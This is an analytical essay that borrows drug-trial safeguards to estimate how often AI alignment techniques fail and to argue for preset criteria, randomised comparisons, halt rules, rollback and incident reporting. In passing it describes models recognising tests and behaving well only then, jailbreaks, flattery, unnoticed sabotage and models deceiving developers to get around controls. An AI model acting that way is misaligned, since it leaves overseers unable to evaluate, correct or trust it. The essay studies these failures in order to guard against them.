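But the lab first has to notice the failure. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the usage data companies already collect, such as clicks and how many users return, doesn't validate their claims about alignment, because it mostly shows whether a product meets the company's own goals. Even data on misbehaviour itself can be noisy. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models,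 perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during deployment. With that much variation, a technique could lose much of its benefit without the change standing out.

### Where alignment testing is at a disadvantage

Models can recognise tests. Suppose a lab's tests would normally catch 80% of non-working techniques, but in a quarter of the cases they would catch, the model recognises the test and behaves well. The false-pass rate then doubles from 20% to 40%, and the PPV falls from 50% to 33%. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

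New models also arrive every few months. If a technique that works on one model has an 85% chance of still working on the next, it has a 52% chance of working four models later. By then, a PPV of 50% would have fallen to 26% unless the lab tested again. The 85% is a guess, but some benefits haven't carried over. OpenAI's confirmation policy lost most of its effect in one model generation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Wichers and colleagues of a prompting method meant to prevent bad behaviour. The method made 2 of 6 models more willing to carry out explicit requests for that behaviour.

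Some users try to make alignment techniques fail, which patients don't do with their medicines. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that people can still "jailbreak" language models, or trick them into ignoring their safety training, despite massive efforts to prevent this. An attacker can try thousands of prompts and share the one that works. A defence that held against every attack in the lab's test set may therefore fail within days, so *π* should be lower for techniques that must withstand deliberate attack.

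Copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that triggers a fault in one is likely to trigger it in many others. When a drug harms only one patient in a hundred, it is usually because people's bodies differ. Shared faults don't change how often techniques fail, but they can make each failure much larger.

### A range of failure rates

A failure rate between about one third and two thirds seems reasonable for a new technique that has passed only its developer's own tests. This range corresponds to the middle row of the first table, where 20% of candidates work and the false-pass rate is between 10% and 40%. The range isn't a confidence interval, and someone who thinks labs mostly choose good candidates could defend a much lower figure.

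| Technique and evidence | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Small change to an established method, passed the developer's tests | 11–33% |
| New technique, passed the developer's tests | 33–67% |
| New technique, also passed a similar second test | 27–60% |
| New technique, also passed a very different second test | 3–11% |
| Technique for removing a hidden fault, checked only by an open-ended audit | 68–76% |

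The two rows with a second test use the 60% and 5% false-pass rates from the earlier example. The last row's range is narrow only because it varies a single input, and the true uncertainty is much larger. None of the rows separately allows for selective reporting or for the lab's move to its next model.

Estimates from medicine provide a rough check on the method. Ioannidis calculated that a positive result from a large, well-run trial is right about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. For small early-phase trials, he put the figure at about 25%. Most alignment tests probably fall between those two kinds of trial. They can be very large, but the conditions are artificial and the developer has a lot of freedom in the analysis.

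A lab could narrow the range by measuring its false-pass rate. It would run its normal tests on dummy techniques, such as training changes that should have no effect or that only teach a model what the tests look like. If 2 of 40 dummies passed, the false-pass rate for techniques of that kind would probably be below 17%, and the higher estimates for new techniques would look too pessimistic. A lab couldn't train 40 frontier models for this, but it could use small models or short runs at the end of training.

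A lab would learn even more by following up on the techniques it adopted. If it checked 20 of them in deployment and 4 had failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 6% and 44%. If 10 had failed, the rate would probably be between 27% and 73%, which is hardly narrower than the range guessed for new techniques. The lab would have to choose the 20 before knowing which had failed.

### How often and how badly

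The danger from an unreliable technique depends on how much harm each failure does as well as how often it fails. Suppose that training against flattery fails half the time and training against sabotage fails 5% of the time. If a failure to prevent sabotage does 100 times as much harm as a failure to prevent flattery, the expected harm from sabotage is ten times as great.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment similarly separates the probability of misalignment from the risk it poses. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains that the company treats the probability of known kinds of misalignment as high, because it has seen examples. But it rates the risk from them as low, because it expects them to do little harm and thinks it would probably catch and stop most of that harm. Techniques can therefore fail fairly often without contradicting the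 "low" rating.

But the harm from each failure is likely to grow. According to the same post, part of Anthropic's argument is that current models aren't capable enough to carry out every step a catastrophe would require. If the failure rate stays at 50% while models gain more access and skill, the expected harm rises.

Labs also use several techniques at once, so the failure of one needn't lead to disaster. The protection this gives depends on whether the techniques fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincided. Dung and Mai compared seven types of technique with seven general ways of failing, such as a sudden jump in what models can do, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many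 of them. Their analysis is theoretical, and nobody has measured how correlated the failures are in deployed models.

Whether techniques fail together affects which one a lab should add next. Suppose a lab already uses two techniques that each fail half the time, always together. If it adds a third that fails 30% of the time, but only when the other two fail, all three will fail together 30% of the time. If it instead adds a less reliable technique that fails half the time, independently of the other two, all three will fail together only 25% of the time.

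## Staged testing and monitoring after release

If a third or more of new alignment techniques fail after passing their developer's tests, a lab has to catch those failures early and limit the harm they do. Drug companies have a similar problem, since half of the drugs that pass Phase II never reach the market. Companies test a drug on more people only as the evidence improves, and regulators keep looking for harm after they approve it.

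### Writing the criteria first

A stage gate is a point at which a company must decide whether to continue. Mann and colleagues explain that after Phase II, a company can start Phase III, run another Phase II study or drop the drug. They think companies should judge a Phase II trial by whether it leads to an accurate decision, rather than by whether the drug advances. A company that rewards staff only for advancing drugs will probably advance some that it should have dropped.

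A company can make this decision honestly more easily if it chooses the criterion before it has any results. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* analyses programmes in which the company continues only if the drug's estimated effect reaches a preset minimum. The company may first discount the estimate to allow for the winner's curse. If the minimum is a 4-point reduction in blood pressure and the discount is 20%, a 4.5-point reduction in Phase II would count as 3.6 points, and the company would stop.

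Some researchers add a middle category. *Oral glycoside supplement (triterpenoid saponins)* describes a trial of a supplement for an eye disease, with traffic-light criteria for moving to Phase III. The rating is green if at least 90% of participants stay in the trial, amber if between 50% and 90% stay, and red if fewer than 50% stay. If it is amber, the researchers go on only after making changes. These criteria test whether a larger trial is practical, not whether the supplement works, but the same format could apply to results.

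A lab might rate a model green if it guesses passwords in under 2% of test runs, red if it does so in over 10%, and amber in between. An amber rating would mean more training and a retest in new scenarios. The lab would write down these rules before testing and name the person who decides, ideally someone outside the team that built the model.

A model should have to pass its first review before employees use it, because they are the first people exposed to it. The FDA reviews a company's trial plans before the first human dose, years before it decides whether to approve the drug. A lab that reviewed only the models it planned to sell would have skipped the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

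### Stopping a trial early

Patients can be harmed before a trial ends, so large trials usually have stopping rules. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial plans, recommends that researchers state in advance who will see the interim results and who will decide whether to stop the trial.

Because repeated looks at the data make a false positive more likely, each look needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes three standard sets, known by their inventors' names. Suppose investigators look after each fifth of the data and want an overall false-positive rate of about 5%. They would stop if the *p*-value fell below these levels:

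| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 | about 0.05 |

Pocock's thresholds make it fairly easy to stop early, but the final analysis then has to meet a stricter standard. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds make it almost impossible to stop at the first look, when estimates are least reliable. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which tests antibiotics in premature babies, uses thresholds like O'Brien and Fleming's. After a third of the babies have enrolled, its safety board can recommend stopping if one group has more bad outcomes and the *p*-value is below 0.00025.

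Investigators can also set a futility threshold for ending a trial that has become unlikely to succeed. An AI lab could use one to save computing power. It would need the efficacy thresholds whenever its staff watch test results come in and can stop testing at any time.

### One pivotal trial or two

A pivotal trial is one that a regulator relies on for approval. In 1962, Congress required companies to provide substantial evidence that their drugs work, and the FDA took this to mean two well-controlled trials, according to STAT.

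*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the statistical reason for running two trials. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking significantly beneficial in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance in both. Suppose one in ten of the drugs that companies test works, and each trial has 80% power. A drug would then have a 78% chance of working after one successful trial and a 99% chance after two, though a fifth of the working drugs that passed the first trial would fail the second.

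Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, wrote this to announce that one trial would now be the default. Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, so the announcement changed the agency's practice but not the law. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were already most often based on one study.

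The current rule is one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), published in June, announced nonbinding draft guidance on what companies should submit.

Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and delays useful drugs. They also point out that two trials with a poor comparison group can both be wrong, and they expect reviewers to examine a single trial more carefully. But a company that runs only one trial has no backup if that trial is ruined. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* gives an example in which a supply failure has a 4% chance of ruining any given trial. The chance of having no intact trial is then 0.16% with two trials and 4% with one.

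European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally strong. In September, their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". Former FDA officials also criticised how the agency developed and announced its own single-trial policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

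The case for requiring only one trial depends on understanding how the drug works. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or if the trial measured a short-term or surrogate outcome. Most evidence for alignment techniques has both weaknesses, so an AI lab can't use the FDA's new one-trial default to justify skipping a second test.

### Randomised comparisons of AI models

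An AI lab could test an alignment technique by running something like a pivotal trial on its own users. It would train one version of a model with the technique and one without, assign users to them at random, and have graders score misbehaviour without knowing which version they were reading. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o assigned users at random but measured whether they liked the answers, whereas a trial of an alignment technique would have to measure the behaviour the technique is meant to change.

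*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the most detailed advice on randomised trials in AI, but it covers a different kind of experiment, in which people given access to AI are compared with people who don't have it. It sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern whether the trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, how far the result applies elsewhere and whether the statistics support it. The fifth is transparency. The guidelines are a non-binding proposal.

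Several of these warnings also apply to comparisons of two models. The company shouldn't change either model or its standing instructions during the trial. If colleagues share their work, it should assign each team to a single version so that the other group's model doesn't affect their results. It should treat the result as information only about the versions, users and tasks in the trial.

A lab shouldn't remove an important protection from real users just to test whether it works. For techniques meant to prevent serious harm, it could compare versions of the model with and without the technique on replayed conversations or in a sealed environment. It could reserve live trials for techniques whose benefit is doubtful and whose absence would do little damage.

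### Whether models change too quickly for trials

Drugs spend about seven years in human trials, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks. Many people in AI therefore think trials are impractical, and for some questions they are right. For example, the trial that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work took so long that the models it tested were out of date by the end.

But drug trials are slow largely because the human body changes slowly. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens bones. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are fairly rare. Instances of a chatbot's misbehaviour accumulate with use, and a popular chatbot gets a great deal of use in a day. Suppose a serious kind of misbehaviour occurs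 once in 10,000 conversations and a technique is supposed to halve that rate. A lab would need about 470,000 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a widely used chatbot, most of the delay would come from training the second version and checking the graders.

The objection is stronger for harms that take time to develop, such as users becoming dependent on a model, and for sabotage that goes unnoticed for months. It is strongest for catastrophes, because testers can't wait for one to happen.

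Labs usually keep using a technique after they retire the model they tested it on, so a trial's result can inform the decision to use the technique again even if it arrives after that model is gone. The lab still has to check that the benefit carries over to the new model. Labs could run a few careful trials a year, on a schedule separate from their releases, to find out which of their quick tests to trust. Until then they would be relying on the quick tests, which is tolerable only if they can withdraw a model that turns out badly.

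### What emerges after a drug is approved

Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of having no cases.

Regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug is approved. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms, and the FDA can require the company to run further studies or add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. It can also seek the drug's withdrawal.

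*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 32% had a safety event after approval. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals (Medical Xpress, 2017). The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

Estimates of how often approved drugs turn out to have safety problems depend on what researchers count. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counted lesser label warnings and found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). Withdrawals are much less common. In Canada, 22 of the 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) were withdrawn, according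 to *How safe are new drugs?*.

Many safety problems emerge after approval, but most lead to a warning rather than a withdrawal. These figures cover only safety, so they might never include a drug that turns out to be harmless but ineffective.

### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. In June 2000, the FDA received the results of a trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on naproxen. A warning went onto the label in April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The dates from 2000 onward come from *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reports that over 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time it was withdrawn.

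Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. Graham (2004), who worked in the FDA's drug safety office, told the US Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He based this range on the manufacturer's own trials. His study of patient records suggested nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. *Early Identification* mentions a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure is probably too high because it applies the extra risk from a long trial to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug only briefly.

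Doctors' reports were poorly suited to revealing that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. By one estimate, more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Heart attacks are also common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Graham's team had to compare patients on Vioxx with similar patients on a rival drug, which took nearly three years.

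By Graham's account, early testing did detect the harm from Vioxx, with a company study finding a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks before the FDA approved the drug. He blamed the agency's structure, in which the office that approved a drug also decided what to do if it later seemed dangerous. He said that office usually reacted with denial, and his own office could only try to persuade it. Graham was a party to this dispute, but the conflict of interest he identified doesn't depend on his version of events.

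He also objected that the FDA wanted 95% certainty of harm before acting against a drug. Requiring 95% certainty that a drug worked before approving it protected patients, but applying the same standard to harm exposed them to risk. He told the senators that most people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%, without waiting for it to reach 95%.

### Halting and reversing an AI release

A lab can put Graham's argument into practice by releasing a model to a small share of users and stating beforehand what would make it halt the release. Suppose the lab forecasts from its tests one serious incident per 10,000 sessions. It allows 20,000 sessions, so it expects two. The table shows the chance that the lab will halt the release under two rules.

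| Rule | Forecast is right | True rate is twice the forecast | True rate is five times the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at 4 incidents | 14% | 57% | 99% |
| Halt at 6 incidents | 2% | 21% | 93% |

A lab that insisted on the usual 5% significance level would have to wait for six before halting. If a halt delays the lab by only a few days, four is the better rule, even though it will sometimes stop a model that is as good as the lab forecast.

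After full release, the lab should report incidents along with how much people used the model, so that readers can compare incident rates. A company with 10 incidents in 20 million sessions has five times the rate of a company with 40 incidents in 400 million. Drug regulators often lack good data on how many people took a drug, which they need to turn reports of suspected harm into a rate. AI companies that run their own models have usage data, and they can also search their records for incidents that nobody reported, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack.

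Vioxx suggests that such a search will miss failures that resemble common problems. A break-in at another company is unusual enough for someone to investigate. But if a model makes its users' code slightly less secure, the extra flaws will blend in with the ones programmers introduce anyway, and only a comparison with another version of the model would reveal them.

Rollback means returning users to an earlier version. For a model that runs on the company's computers, this is much easier than recalling a drug, if the company has kept the old version ready. Nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. Even a successful rollback doesn't undo what the model has already done, which may include writing code for the lab or generating training data for its successor. Following Graham's criticism, the person who can order a rollback shouldn't be the one who approved the release.

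### What the law requires AI companies to report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

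The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or disruption of critical infrastructure.

These duties are narrower than those for drugs. An update that made a model flatter its users, like OpenAI's GPT-4o update, would probably not count as a reportable incident under either law. In California, companies must describe the incident and state whether it involved internal use of the model, but they don't have to report how much the model was used. The state only has to publish an anonymised annual summary, so outsiders won't be able to work out each company's incident rate.

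### A drug-style regulator for AI

Some people want to go further and require a government licence before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that regulators review the most advanced models throughout their development and use, with approval gates at which developers must prove their models are safe. Industry fees would help pay for this.

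Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as required experiments plus a licence that depends on the results, and warn that copying it directly would suit frontier AI badly. The regulated product is hard to define, and nobody knows enough about the possible harms to say what the experiments should test. Risks can also spread from one system to another, and many parties help to build and deploy a model. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

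The most serious difficulty seems to be defining the product. A drug's licence covers a particular molecule for particular uses, but an AI company can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards in an afternoon, and any of these changes can alter its behaviour. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, while requiring it only for new models would let companies make risky changes without review. Approval before sale would also come too late for models that do harm inside the lab.

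The FDA's earlier review, before the first human dose, may therefore be a better model than its final one. Teslo describes an even lighter system in Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee, but sponsors only have to notify the regulator, which can still stop a trial. Industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. A government could similarly require labs to notify it before they use a powerful new model internally, and keep the power to stop that use.

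Delay and cost are drawbacks of approval. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal test, and about 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 58% for drugs in general. Even so, only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late development, and Teslo mainly blames the cost of Phase III, which is $500 million to $1 billion. She also cites a study of cancer research in which private investment favoured the cancers where the FDA accepts quick surrogate measures. An AI regulator that accepted a particular benchmark might likewise steer labs towards techniques that do well on it.

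Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they oversee. Graham accused the FDA's drug centre of treating the industry as its client. But the FDA's harsh judgments of antidepressant trials suggest that a regulator with the data and the power to refuse approval can resist considerable pressure. AI's outside evaluators, who depend on the labs for access, aren't obviously less prone to capture than drug regulators.

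### Which safeguards to adopt first

This ranking is based on both how well each safeguard has worked in medicine and how easily AI labs could adopt it. The order is a judgement, and the safeguards in the middle are ranked closely.

| Rank | Safeguard | Support in medicine | Transfer to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised comparison with a preset outcome | Strong; CAST exposed drugs that had looked successful | Easy for common behaviour, impossible for catastrophes |
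| 2 | Monitoring with a denominator | Strong; about a third of new drugs have later safety events | Easy if the company keeps records |
| 3 | Halt conditions and rollback | Strong; safety boards have ended harmful trials | Easy unless the public has the weights |
| 4 | Criteria written before testing | Moderate | Very easy |
| 5 | Review before internal use | Long-standing practice, but its effect is hard to measure | Fairly easy |
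| 6 | Incident reports to an authority | Mixed; good for unusual harms, poor for common ones | Easy once companies agree on definitions |
| 7 | Approval before release | Strong for drugs | Hard, mainly because models keep changing |

Written criteria rank only fourth because the evidence for them, such as AstraZeneca's overhaul, is indirect. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that AstraZeneca's data came from well-established targets and conventional drug types, so the same approach might help less with something new. A lab should probably start with written criteria anyway, since they take almost no effort and make the first three safeguards work better.

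Approval ranks last because it is so hard to transfer to AI, but drug companies run pivotal trials only because approval requires them. Without an outside requirement, a lab can drop any of the other six when a rival is about to release a better model. A law that required only the first three and let labs choose their techniques would avoid much of the difficulty of licensing each model.
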